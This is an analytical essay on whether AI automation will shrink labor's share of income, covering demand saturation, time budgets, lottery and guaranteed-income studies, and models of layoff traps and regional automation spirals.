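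A smaller share of a larger market can still mean more sales. Trammell says the supply of soda per American has grown many times over in the past century. If it had only tripled, 20 percent of today's market would be more soda than 50 percent of the old one. Coke is also easy to imitate, because buyers pay mostly for a sweet drink and only a little for the name. The dispute is about whether nurses are easy to imitate too, so the analogy can't settle it.

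Trammell grants that it may fail. People spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play, and he finds it hard to imagine that changing for football. His counterexample is the Mona Lisa, which is worth perhaps $900 million, less than the $1.2 billion in today's money that the film *The Da Vinci Code* earned in cinemas. But the film had human stars, so it is an odd example of a product that outcompetes human work.

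The Coke figures, a fall from 50 to 20 percent over 86 years, work out to a decline of about 1.1 percent a year. If human service lost its share of total spending at that rate, a 30 percent share would fall to about 24 percent after 20 years and 15 percent after 65 years. So slow a decline would barely matter to someone who loses a job this decade. But if AI made new products appear five times as fast, the share would halve in 13 years.

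New uses for a machine-made good also don't always grow as fast as its supply. They did for oil, which began as lamp fuel and was later used in cars, jet engines and plastics. Its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold. But the share of the economy spent on computing fell for decades while the number of transistors grew by a factor of trillions, according to research by the economist Chad Jones that Patel described. That pattern seems to have reversed recently. Patel pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips now exist.

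Hubmer found that machines took a growing share of what people paid for most goods. Each of Hubmer's 362 goods is a changing collection of products, and the newer ones use more capital. Trammell therefore suspects that without new inventions, adding machines would have lowered their owners' share. If he is right, automating research would reduce labor's share more than automating any single service would.

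### Land, lawsuits and the wealth leaderboard

Human time is one of several things that machines can't make more of. Trammell lists natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, restricted road lanes, cleared flight paths and patented products. Imas accepts the point in a footnote to his essay, saying that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income.

Other scarce things matter even in the case most favorable to workers, where the ceiling is fixed and machine-made goods end up nearly free. Suppose people spend three dollars on well-located land for every dollar they spend on human service. As the share of spending on machine-made goods falls toward zero, labor's share rises toward 25 percent instead of 100. Housing already takes about a third of American household budgets, and only about 17 cents of each housing dollar goes to workers. But mining is only 1.2 percent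 of US GDP, so not every scarce resource is expensive.

Contests such as lawsuits take up income in a different way, because what matters is how much legal work one side buys compared with the other. In a standard economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each side spends a quarter of what is at stake. Two companies in a dispute over $1 million would spend $250,000 each. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper, both buy ten times as much, their chances stay even, and each still spends $250,000. That money would go to the owners of the AI instead of human lawyers.

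In Trammell's central case, contests neither grow nor shrink as a share of income. Litigation could shrink if, past some point, extra arguments no longer change the verdict. Defense could grow without limit if the larger force almost always wins, since each side then has to keep up with the other. He puts hacking and cybersecurity, marketing, evangelism and beauty products in the same group. Nobody sensible spends more on a contest than the prize is worth, which limits spending on lawsuits and advertising much more than spending on war.

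Some people may also have wants that are never satisfied. Trammell's example is a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, in a future where a unit of machinery can run a happy artificial mind. She values each mind at a small, constant amount, α, so under his original formula she stops buying more machine-made goods for herself once 10e^(−K) falls to α. If α is 0.01, that happens when K reaches about 7. After that, she uses all her extra machinery to create minds and spends none of it on labor. In principle, one such person who keeps saving could end up with nearly all the capital and push labor's share toward zero.

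Trammell's argument applies to causes that can use machines without limit, and few donors support such causes now. Charities hire people, and poor families who receive donations can use the money to hire a teacher or see a doctor.

Longer life is another candidate, but most people's demand for it would saturate too. Someone who discounts the future by 2 percent a year gets 86 percent of the value of living forever from the first 100 years. Only someone who doesn't discount the future at all values each extra century as much as the one before. Trammell also mentions altering the brain so that people can experience more well-being in the same time.

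Trammell argues that the rich can compete for status by owning impressive businesses, such as sports teams, newspapers or rocket companies, or simply by being richer than each other, as well as by hiring staff or buying paintings. Someone who enjoys owning wealth saves more than someone who enjoys spending it, so over time the savers should own most of the wealth. He says that once machines can build machines, two people competing over the size of their capital stocks could be enough to push capital's share of income to 1.

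Imas partly answered this in his interview with Patel. He argued that if people run short of uses for capital, its returns fall, saving becomes less attractive, and the rich spend more. He added that investment has grown greatly since 1820 without labor's share collapsing. Patel objected that past investment needed workers to build factories and railways, while robots could do that work in the future without them. His objection seems right to me only for a fully automated economy. For the next decade or two, the history Imas cites is the better guide, since data centers still need electricians.

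### The exchange between Trammell and Imas

In the comments under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that advanced AI will speed up the creation of new products as well as make existing goods cheaper and people richer, an effect that the mathematical note accompanying the essay leaves out. He wrote that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, but that we still spend almost nothing on them even though we are now hundreds of times richer.

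Imas replied that performers are the wrong stand-in for the relational sector, because most of its jobs are in care, teaching and hospitality, where he expects customers to keep paying for the human part. Trammell partly agreed, writing that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, the relational share may have risen a lot over the centuries and could keep rising.

Neither stand-in is good. Counting only performers is too narrow, because few people would call nursing or teaching a performance. All care and teaching is too broad a category, because families have mostly hired nurses and teachers for treatment and lessons that nobody else could provide. Trammell lists haircuts, nursing and teaching as services whose labor is hard to replace, and attributes this to human minds and hands being more capable than any machine. So the long growth of these services fits both views. It would favor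 Imas's view only if people kept paying for nurses after a machine could nurse equally well.

They also disagreed about whether what today's billionaires buy, such as handmade clothes and art, shows what other people will buy later. Trammell wrote that using billionaires as a guide is like predicting the budget of an American who earns $40,000 in 2026 from the budget of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. The medieval rich spent heavily on human service partly because nobody had invented most of what the American buys.

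Imas thinks the comparison fails because medieval buyers couldn't choose between handmade goods and cheap, automated ones. Today's rich have that choice and still lean toward human work, so he expects many of the new products to be relational too. Trammell answered that the rich may favor human work only because the machine-made goods they would prefer don't exist yet, so tomorrow's middle class could be richer than today's billionaires and still spend less on human service.

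History gives some support to each. New products often start as luxuries for the rich and become ordinary as costs fall, according to *Transforming Luxury to Necessity*, a paper on inequality and innovation. In those cases, what the rich buy shows what others will buy later. But in 1900 well-off American households kept servants, while households with comparable means today mostly own a washing machine and a dishwasher. They also eat out and pay for child care, so some of the spending on servants shifted to other services. Although the spending of today's rich is a reasonable guide to demand for things that already exist, it is a poor guide to how much of the budget will go to things not yet invented.

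Imas eventually conceded that he had overstated the difference between the two essays and that they address overlapping questions. Both predict new machine-made goods, but they differ on whether those goods will outweigh the shift toward services in which people matter. Imas later told Patel that if machine-made varieties multiply fast enough and human ones don't, labor's share goes to zero. Trammell allows that people may also invent new human-intrinsic goods, but he thinks the range is much narrower because it is limited to what humans can do.

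### Why labor's share has not collapsed before

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, answers Trammell by pointing out that spending shifted over the past century to services, which pay a larger part of each dollar to workers. Albrecht's earlier essay, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), describes capital's share of income as historically stable at around 30 to 40 percent, which leaves labor with most of the rest. Imas, citing *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (Atkeson, 2020), told Patel that the decline in labor's share since the 1980s may come from changes in accounting. The standard measures do show a decline, but labor still receives more than half of income after two centuries of new machines and products.

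Trammell's explanation is that nothing has been fully automated yet. He told Patel that even for computers and electronics, about half of each dollar spent goes to labor across the whole supply chain. On this view, the past two centuries do not test his prediction, because machines have always needed people somewhere.

The history of horses shows how such a record can mislead. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* says that canals and many other inventions made horses more productive for centuries, and that when railways took over some of their work, people found other work for them. By Albrecht's figures, the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. Engines then replaced horses in almost all their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left. Someone who relied on the growth up to 1920 would have predicted the next 40 years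 badly. Albrecht replies that when people stopped needing horses for one kind of work, they had nothing else to spend the money on that still involved a horse.

To put a floor under labor's share, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that the other 15 percent of spending goes to things that are at least 30 percent labor. Labor's share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent

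The arithmetic is right, but both numbers are assumptions. Trammell doesn't deny that some human services will survive, but he thinks their share of spending will keep shrinking. If it fell from 15 percent to 2 percent, the floor would be 0.6 percent. He also writes that a labor share stuck below 5 percent would have much the same consequences for inequality as one of zero, so Albrecht's floor of 4.5 percent is consistent with Trammell's forecast. Albrecht points out that workers could still be better off, but with a labor share of 4.5 percent, the economy would have to be about twelve times its present size for total pay to match today's.

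Albrecht's earlier essay makes a stronger objection. Unless machines replace people perfectly at everything, labor's share reaches zero only if capital keeps growing without limit. Investors will fund that growth only if each new machine earns more than it costs to own, however many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year because better hardware appears, and savers want a 3 percent return for waiting, a machine has to earn 33 percent a year. Machines can't keep earning that much forever if land or energy runs short.

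The 33 percent figure overstates the hurdle. When hardware loses value because new hardware does the same work for less, replacing it also costs less, so the amount of useful machinery can keep growing. New products would also help investors by giving the extra machines something worth making. Scarce land and energy are the better reason to doubt that labor's share will fall to zero, although the income would then go to their owners.

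### New goods that start out handmade

*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) offers another explanation for the stable labor share. It ranks goods by quality. At first only people can make the best ones, and by the time machines can make them, people have moved on to making something better. Demand shifts to better goods as fast as automation advances, so labor's share of income stays constant. American data roughly fit this pattern. After the 1940s, capital per dollar of output rose in farming and manufacturing as their shares of the economy fell, while services grew and used slightly less capital per dollar.

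The result depends on machines always being one step behind. In the model, about 27 percent of demand, at equal prices, is for goods too advanced for machines. That share would fall to 10 percent if machines could make the next good on the ranking, 3.6 percent if they could make the next two, and 1.3 percent if they could make the next three. If AI could make every new good from the start, nothing would be left for labor. Struck and Velic assume the lag on the grounds that the more sophisticated machines a new good needs don't exist at first.

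In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share settles at about 40 percent of income if automation brings no new labor-intensive tasks, and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance the automated ones. The simulation takes the number of new tasks as given, so it can't be used to judge which outcome is more likely.

Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games bears on the assumption because the AI came up with the improvements as well as the code. It sent the coding agent a single message, which averaged 235 words. Professionals' messages for a game totaled 89 words on average, and amateurs' totaled 60. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative than those of either group. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI did better partly because it had more ideas, which were about as good on average as people's. Designers who had watched the AI work still did worse than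 it did.

The human designers didn't expect this. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs expected their own game to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea. If workers elsewhere are as confident, many will train for creative jobs that are less safe than they think.

An improved falling-blocks game is still only a small novelty. The researchers supplied a simple version of each game to start from, and a finished game can be copied for free, without a factory. A new medical device needs trials, suppliers and a first production run, and people may do much of that work for years after AI can design the device. The lag that Struck and Velic rely on could therefore disappear first for software, images and text, and last longer for things that somebody has to build, install or test on patients.

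## Allow for the limited time people have to consume

New products compete for people's hours as well as their money. Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) treats a household as a small factory that combines the things it buys with its own time. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, so its full cost is the ticket price plus what the playgoer could have earned in that time. If the ticket costs $60 and the playgoer could earn $30 an hour during a four-hour evening, the full cost is $180, three times the ticket price.

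Becker put money and time into a single budget:

spending + hourly pay × hours not worked = unearned income + hourly pay × all hours

It therefore matters whether people get richer from higher pay or from unearned income, such as dividends. If the playgoer's pay doubles and the ticket price stays the same, the play's full cost rises to $300, while a sweater costs the same as before. Becker concluded that higher pay makes people richer but also discourages activities that take a lot of time. Unearned income doesn't discourage them. People who receive it want more of most things, need more time to enjoy them, and so work less.

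Someone without a job gives up no pay by going to the theater, but still has only 24 hours a day. In his Nobel lecture, Becker observed that goods have multiplied in rich countries while the time to consume them has not, so time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant. Limited time particularly restricts demand for tutors, therapists and guides, because customers have to be present for the service.

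### When better machines win the customer's time

Trammell's Forethought essay adapts his model of spending to include time:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

L is now the share of their time that people spend on human-provided goods, K is again the quantity of machine-made goods, and N is the quality of those goods. Time spent on human-provided goods is worth 1, and time spent on machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). Once N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, people are better off spending all their time on machine-made goods, so they choose L = 0 even if the human service is free.

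This happens when K reaches 0.69 if N is 2, and when K reaches 2.4 if N is 1.1. If N is 1 or less, it never happens, however much the machines produce. So in this model, better machines threaten human work more than additional machines do.

The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the tenth hour with a person is worth as much as the first. If the value of human-provided time is instead 2√L, the first hours are worth the most, and human services survive but can shrink to a small part of the week. People spend a quarter of their time on human-provided goods when machine-made time is worth 2, and 4 percent, or about four waking hours a week, when it is worth 5.

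Trammell gives the example of taxis. Many riders prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and he argues that rich people with this preference wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free, just as few people would go back to riding slow horses. Someone can own two sweaters but can't take two taxis at once. Similarly, he notes, people spend more in total on movies than on live theater, although a theater ticket often costs more. Appetite, stamina and room in the house limit consumption in the same way. A meal cooked by a person, for example, takes the place of another meal.

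A reader who commented on Trammell's essay calls the taxi example a bit of a strawman, because the person providing a service is often part of the service itself. A workshop on intimacy led by a robot, for instance, would be a different service rather than a slightly worse one. The objection is fair, since most taxi passengers pay to get somewhere and the driver's company is incidental. The reader also points out that nearly everyone would choose a future with other people in it over one without them, though friends and family can satisfy that wish without being paid.

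The time limit doesn't apply to goods that only need a human touch somewhere in their production. Trammell mentions a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch and a machine-cooked meal with a pinch of salt added by a person. He doubts many people would care about such touches, and even if they did, adding the salt would employ very few people.

### An hours budget

If adults worked an average of 30 hours a week serving one customer at a time, they would also have to spend an average of 30 hours a week as customers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over had about 105 waking hours a week in 2025, including 36 hours of leisure. They would therefore have to spend five sixths of their leisure as customers.

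| Activity, ages 15 and over, 2025 | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Working, averaged over everyone, employed or not | 21.2 |
| Leisure and sports | 36.1 |
| of which watching television | 18.3 |
| of which socializing | 4.1 |
| Eating and drinking | 8.5 |
| Attending class | 1.5 |
| Using professional and personal care services | 0.7 |

The last row covers visits to doctors, lawyers, banks and hairdressers, including time spent waiting but not travel. People would have to spend roughly thirty times as long on one-to-one services for those services to replace all the work Americans do now. The row leaves out restaurant meals and concerts, which the survey counts under eating and leisure. The survey excludes children under 15, who spend much of their week with teachers. The 2025 figures are also missing data from September 30 to November 11, mostly because of the federal government shutdown.

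Few services are strictly one-to-one, so a more realistic budget needs the number of paid hours behind each hour of a customer's time:

paid hours per customer hour = staff per customer × (1 + preparation hours per hour of service)

This number is lower when customers share a provider, and higher when the service takes preparation or several staff serve one customer, as in an operating room. Trammell gives the example of a musician who performs a song that took years to write on an instrument that took years to master, which lets listeners consume a lot of labor at once. The next table applies the formula to an invented adult who buys far more human service than most people do today.

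| Service | Staff per customer | Preparation per hour of service | Paid hours per customer hour | Customer's hours per week | Work supported per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lessons and therapy | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Restaurants and cafés | 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.80 |
| Classes | 1/25 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Concerts and theater | 1/50 | 20 | 0.42 | 3 | 1.26 |
| Medical visits | 2 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
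| **Total** | | | **0.52** | **16.5** | **8.55** |

This adult spends nearly as many hours with paid people as Americans now spend watching television. If everyone did the same, these services would support about 8.6 hours of work per adult per week, or 40 percent of today's average. Each hour on stage takes twenty hours of preparation, but concerts still support less work per customer hour than private lessons because fifty listeners share each performer.

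Care of children and the sick changes the total most, because the people receiving it don't give up time they would otherwise spend as customers elsewhere. Suppose every 100 adults have 20 children or frail relatives who each need 60 hours of waking care a week. One paid carer for every three of them would add 4 hours of work per adult a week. One carer for each would add 12, bringing the total to 20.6 hours, close to today's 21.2.

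Much of this care is now unpaid. Adults with a child under 6 at home spend 2.3 hours a day mainly looking after children, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those with a child under 13 also spend 5.1 hours a day looking after a child while mainly doing something else. Paying someone to take over saves parents time, whereas a therapy session takes up the client's time, so the time limit is weakest for child care. But the number of children can change. Trammell cites Yanagimoto's argument that people have fewer children partly because raising a child is only about as fun as it ever was, while the other uses of a parent's time keep improving.

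An aging population has more time to consume, because Americans aged 75 and over have 7.4 hours of leisure a day, against 3.9 hours for those aged 35 to 44. Between 2015 and 2025, however, socializing fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day, while games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes. This is only weak evidence for Trammell's view, because socializing is mostly unpaid and some of it may have moved to messages and calls, which the survey counts separately.

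The limited time people have to consume constrains only work that customers have to be present for. Most people today produce goods or services that others use without spending time with the worker, such as houses, electricity and insurance. The time limit becomes important as machines take over that work, and would matter most in the fully automated economy that Trammell describes.

### Working less

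Displaced workers could also be reabsorbed into shorter jobs. Shorter hours spread the remaining work among more people and give customers more time. Americans now divide about 57 hours a week between work and leisure. Suppose human services were the only work left, people spent half their free time on them, and each customer hour took 0.52 paid hours, as in the table above. Then

hours of work = 0.5 × 0.52 × (57 − hours of work)

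which gives about 12 hours a week per adult. Whether that means everyone working 12 hours or half of adults working 24 depends on employers, laws and who needs the money.

Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that as people got richer over more than a century, hours worked across countries fell by a little less than 0.5 percent a year, a pace that would halve them in 150 to 175 years. Higher pay encourages work because an hour off means giving up more income, but it also encourages leisure because people are richer. In their model, the second effect is slightly stronger. The United States since 1950 is an exception, because so many more people took jobs that total hours per adult hardly changed even as the average worker's hours fell.

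In the simplest version of their theory, working hours keep falling only if the value of an extra unit of consumption drops by more than half each time productivity doubles. Total spending on machine-made goods shrinks beyond the same threshold in Trammell's original model. The long decline in hours is therefore a modest sign that people tire of consumption as a whole, though only slightly faster than the threshold requires.

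Comparisons between countries give less consistent results. *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) compares 48 countries using household surveys that covered the whole year and asked about actual hours in all jobs. Adults worked an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of these countries and 18.9 in the richest third. The paper estimates that adults work about 10 percent fewer hours in countries where output per hour is twice as high. About three quarters of the gap between poor and rich countries comes from fewer people having jobs, and the rest from shorter hours among those who do.

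*Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025) uses surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population and finds only a weak relation between hours worked and income. According to the IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), hours per adult are lowest in poor and rich countries and highest in middle-income ones. The newer data cover far more people, but Bick and colleagues were stricter about which surveys they compared. The two datasets differ mainly on poor countries, and both show people in rich countries working less than those in middle-income ones.

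Gethin and Saez find that the decline in working hours is concentrated among people under 20 and over 60, and trace it to schooling and pensions. The IMF article reports that national income no longer predicts hours once these are taken into account. Income still matters, because rich countries can afford more schooling and earlier retirement. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick and colleagues compare rising income with taxes in a model of labor supply and conclude that income is the main cause. The evidence on schooling and pensions suggests that people work less mostly by starting work later and retiring earlier, and pension rules affect how early they can retire.

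Bick and colleagues find that within most countries, better-paid workers work fewer hours, but in the richest countries hours stay flat or rise with pay. In the United States, the people best able to afford human services are therefore often short of time to use them, as Becker's theory would predict for people with high hourly pay.

### Keynes's forecast and the lottery

Employed Americans worked about 35 hours a week in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If that fell by 0.45 percent a year, it would take almost 190 years to reach the 15-hour week Keynes predicted. If hours responded to productivity as they have in the past, and AI raised productivity growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, reaching 15 hours would take about 40 years. The 40-year estimate assumes that pay rises with productivity, which may not happen if machines replace workers.

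Boppart and Krusell judge that Keynes was "wildly off quantitatively" but right that working hours would fall. Annual hours per worker in rich countries have roughly halved since the late nineteenth century, from 2,700–3,500 to 1,300–1,800, according to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*. But Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, estimates that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home over a lifetime rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011, more than Keynes would have expected. Much of the increase came from longer retirement.

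Lottery winners show how people respond to money they didn't work for. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records to compare 90,731 working-age winners of at least $30,000 with people who won in later years. Winners' own earnings fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11 percent, and stayed lower. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and consumed 60 cents more. The poorest quarter spent most of the extra money, while the richest quarter used more of it to work less.

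Swedish lottery winners cut back much less. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, estimate that over a lifetime a dollar of unearned income lowers earnings by 17 cents for a 20-year-old and 4 cents for a 60-year-old. The difference between the countries makes it risky to apply either country's estimates elsewhere.

The result of an American experiment falls between the two. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group that received $50 a month. Recipients of the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market. Their households earned about 28 cents less per dollar received.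 They used most of the freed time for leisure, with no detectable increase in child care, exercise or self-improvement. They also spent more money, mainly on services and nondurable goods.

If everyone received dividends from AI, people would probably want to work less and buy more, which would leave fewer workers for each job. The size of the effect could differ from that in these studies, because a lottery winner cuts back while wages and prices stay the same. If many nurses and waiters cut back at once, their pay would have to rise, and some would go back to working more. The studies also cover people who chose to work less. A bookkeeper whose job has disappeared can work shorter hours only if an employer offers a part-time job and the pay, plus any other income, is enough to live on.

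## Check who will have the money to spend

A shop with too few customers may be selling something people have had enough of, or something they want but can't afford. Only the first is demand saturation. Sales figures can look the same in both cases, but extra income would raise sales a great deal only in the second.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* includes a parable, credited to Tom Cunningham, that illustrates both problems. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners of equipment, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When self-operating nets replace the people who fish, those workers pick coconuts instead. Then machines replace the pickers too, and the workers earn nothing. Demand falls to the 200 units a day that the owners want, although the machines could produce 10,000.

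Suppose the workers would also be full at 10 of each. If they had the money, sales would rise by 2,000 units to 2,200, so those 2,000 went unsold because the workers couldn't pay. The remaining 7,800 would stay unsold however the islanders divided their income, because nobody wants them.

Most real households behave like the workers, since both the lottery winners and the recipients of a guaranteed income bought more when they had more money.

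### Could the whole economy shrink?

Imas turns the parable into a model in which firms produce only what customers will buy. It depends on how much of each extra dollar people spend, which economists call the marginal propensity to consume:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average spending rate)

average spending rate = labor share × workers' rate + (1 − labor share) × owners' rate

Baseline consumption is what people buy regardless of their current income. It rises when prices fall, but only up to a ceiling, because people eventually have enough.

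In Imas's example, workers spend 90 percent of each extra dollar and owners 20 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, the average rate is 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38 gives an output of 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Baseline consumption rises only to 40, the average rate falls to 0.235, and

output = 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52

Imas doubts this would happen, partly because the labor share would have to fall so far. But with these numbers, output shrinks as soon as the labor share drops below 57 percent. At a labor share of 5 percent, baseline consumption would have to double to keep output at 100.

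American history suggests that the model leaves out something important. In the model's equation, the fall in the labor share since the early 1950s would have cut output by about 20 percent if baseline consumption had stayed the same, but output grew several times over. People found new things to buy, and firms invested much of what the owners saved.

Imas adds investment in a second version of the model. Firms initially invest 15 percent of output, so baseline consumption must be 23 for output to be 100. After the labor share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to absorb the owners' savings. If firms keep investing 15 percent, output falls to 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. Normally, extra saving pushes interest rates down until firms want to invest more. Output stays low only if rates can't fall far enough, or if firms expect no customers for what new machines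 would make.

Imas considers it unrealistic to invest over 50 percent of output without many more profitable projects. But China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for most of the past two decades, and such projects would be unusually easy to find once machines can do most work.

*Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas also describes, has the opposite problem, too little saving. In the model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. Software that lasts longer reduces the need for new programmers, so wages and savings fall. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8 percent and then drops to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

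### Why a collapse is unlikely and workers could still be poor

Imas told Patel that total output would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they want and also didn't invest their savings. Patel found the second condition especially hard to believe, because it would mean people who had just built general AI saw no reason to build more data centers. The first condition is also doubtful, because owners who want what others can't have may never reach a limit.

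Owners can also finance automation without workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when savings from the income of machines and AI cover the full cost of further automation. Until then, automation still draws on workers' savings, which it may be eroding. Afterward, it can continue even if labor income shrinks.

Trammell told Patel that if machines become productive enough to replace most workers, savings will earn very high returns, machine-made goods will rapidly become cheaper, or both. Either way, modest savings would buy a lot, but a family with no savings and no wages would gain nothing from lower prices.

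These replies are convincing about total output, but they don't show that displaced workers will have an income. An economy in which robots build robots for a few owners could grow quickly without paying anyone else. Imas similarly warns that growth figures could look healthy while many people are much worse off.

Even so, wages might not fall. Trammell writes in his Forethought essay that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, because people still gain from trading with machines that are better at some tasks than at others. He also thinks wages could fall to zero. Restrepo (2025) expects wages to settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, while labor's share of income tends to zero. If so, how many of one another's services workers could buy would depend on the price of computing power.

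### The layoff trap

A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the sales lost when those workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that this leads competing firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits. In its model, an industry of identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate, and each additional task is harder to automate than the last. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's product.

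Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, a saving of $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay, from new jobs or benefits, and spend half of any income on the industry's product. Each automated task removes $35 of demand (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). If seven firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates loses only $5.

If the extra cost of integrating AI rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks automated, each firm stops at 65 percent, where that cost reaches $65 ($70 − $5). If the seven firms chose together, they would stop at 35 percent ($70 − $35). Stopping at 35 percent raises each firm's profit by 6.1 percent of its original wage bill, while stopping at 65 percent raises it by only 1.6 percent. An agreement to stop at 35 percent wouldn't last, because each firm earns more by automating further, whatever the others do. Excess automation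 is worse in industries with many competitors, since each firm bears a smaller part of the lost demand. A monopolist bears all of it, so it has no reason to automate too much.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, which is $30 here. By their reasoning, a universal basic income doesn't change how much firms automate, because it raises sales equally for firms that automate and firms that don't. A tax on profits doesn't either, because the most profitable level of automation is the same with or without it. Retraining and employee shareholding reduce the loss to rivals. If retrained workers ended up earning more than before, rivals would gain from automation, and firms would automate too little.

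An extension of the model includes owners' spending, but this changes the result little. If owners spend 20 percent of profits on the industry's product, the seven firms automate 64 percent of tasks instead of 65.

A bigger weakness is how the model measures harm. Firms make the same quantity whether people or machines do the work, and the price falls until everything sells. Lost demand therefore lowers prices rather than idling factories, and customers get the same goods for less. The calculation includes owners' profits and workers' money income but leaves out that benefit to customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge something close to this when they let AI raise output, noting that their measure understates the gain in real consumption. The model is therefore good evidence that competing firms ignore part of the cost of layoffs, but weaker evidence that society as a whole loses.

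They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain otherwise. They note that displacement so far hasn't been large or fast enough to test this.

### The reverse big push

In the layoff trap, firms automate regardless of what they expect other firms to do. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the outcome can depend on those expectations. The model covers law firms, design studios and similar businesses in one region. All of them already use AI, and each chooses whether to keep its whole team of specialists or replace part of it with AI. A team is a fixed cost, while AI fees rise with sales and leave the region. The fees take a smaller share of each sales dollar when specialists make the service more valuable.

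This made-up example uses their formulas. A full team costs $100, and automation would cut that by $57. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 90 percent of its sales, and an automated firm keeps 70 percent. Clients outside the region spend $250 at each firm, local workers spend half their wages on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. Sales per firm are $300 if all firms keep their teams and $271.50 if all automate.

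| What the other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit after automating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $170 | $167 |
| Automate | $144 | $147 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so a market where firms have teams can last, and so can one where they don't. All the firms are better off when they all have teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money. Because firms reorganize at different times, the same number of surviving teams can lead to recovery if firms expect the local market to grow, or to more layoffs if they expect it to shrink.

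In the example, this happens only in a narrow range, when automation saves between about 54.5 and 60 percent of payroll. Below that range all firms keep their teams, and above it all automate. Falling wages narrow the range further because they make it cheaper to rebuild a team. Local ownership keeps profits in the region, but in Banerjee and Wang's model it can widen the range, because AI fees still leave and local spending magnifies the loss.

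The proposed remedy is a payment from firms that have automated to firms that keep their teams. If half the firms in the example had automated, each of those would pay $11.40 and each firm with a team would receive $11.40. The payments cost the government nothing and end once every firm has a team again. California and China have promoted electric cars with similar schemes, in which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments may not be enough if firms still expect a slump, and when few teams are left, rebuilding them can cost more than it is worth.

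Some of what the region loses goes to AI suppliers and shareholders elsewhere, who may spend it there. The model therefore fits a city that loses its office jobs better than it fits the world economy. Banerjee and Wang find that the trap also weakens as more displaced workers replace their lost earnings and keep spending locally.

### What the richest Americans spend and save

If AI moves income toward owners of capital, workers' prospects will depend more on how the rich use their money. Estimates of how much of consumer spending comes from the rich differ widely. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reports a Moody's Analytics estimate that the top tenth of earners did 49.2 percent of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1989. In the official survey, the top tenth's share was 22.9 percent in 2024, down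 slightly from 2014, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Neither figure is reliable. The official survey misses many affluent households. The Dallas Fed points out that the top fifth receives about 47 percent of income in the official sample, compared with 60 percent in the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. The top tenth's true share of spending probably lies between the two estimates.

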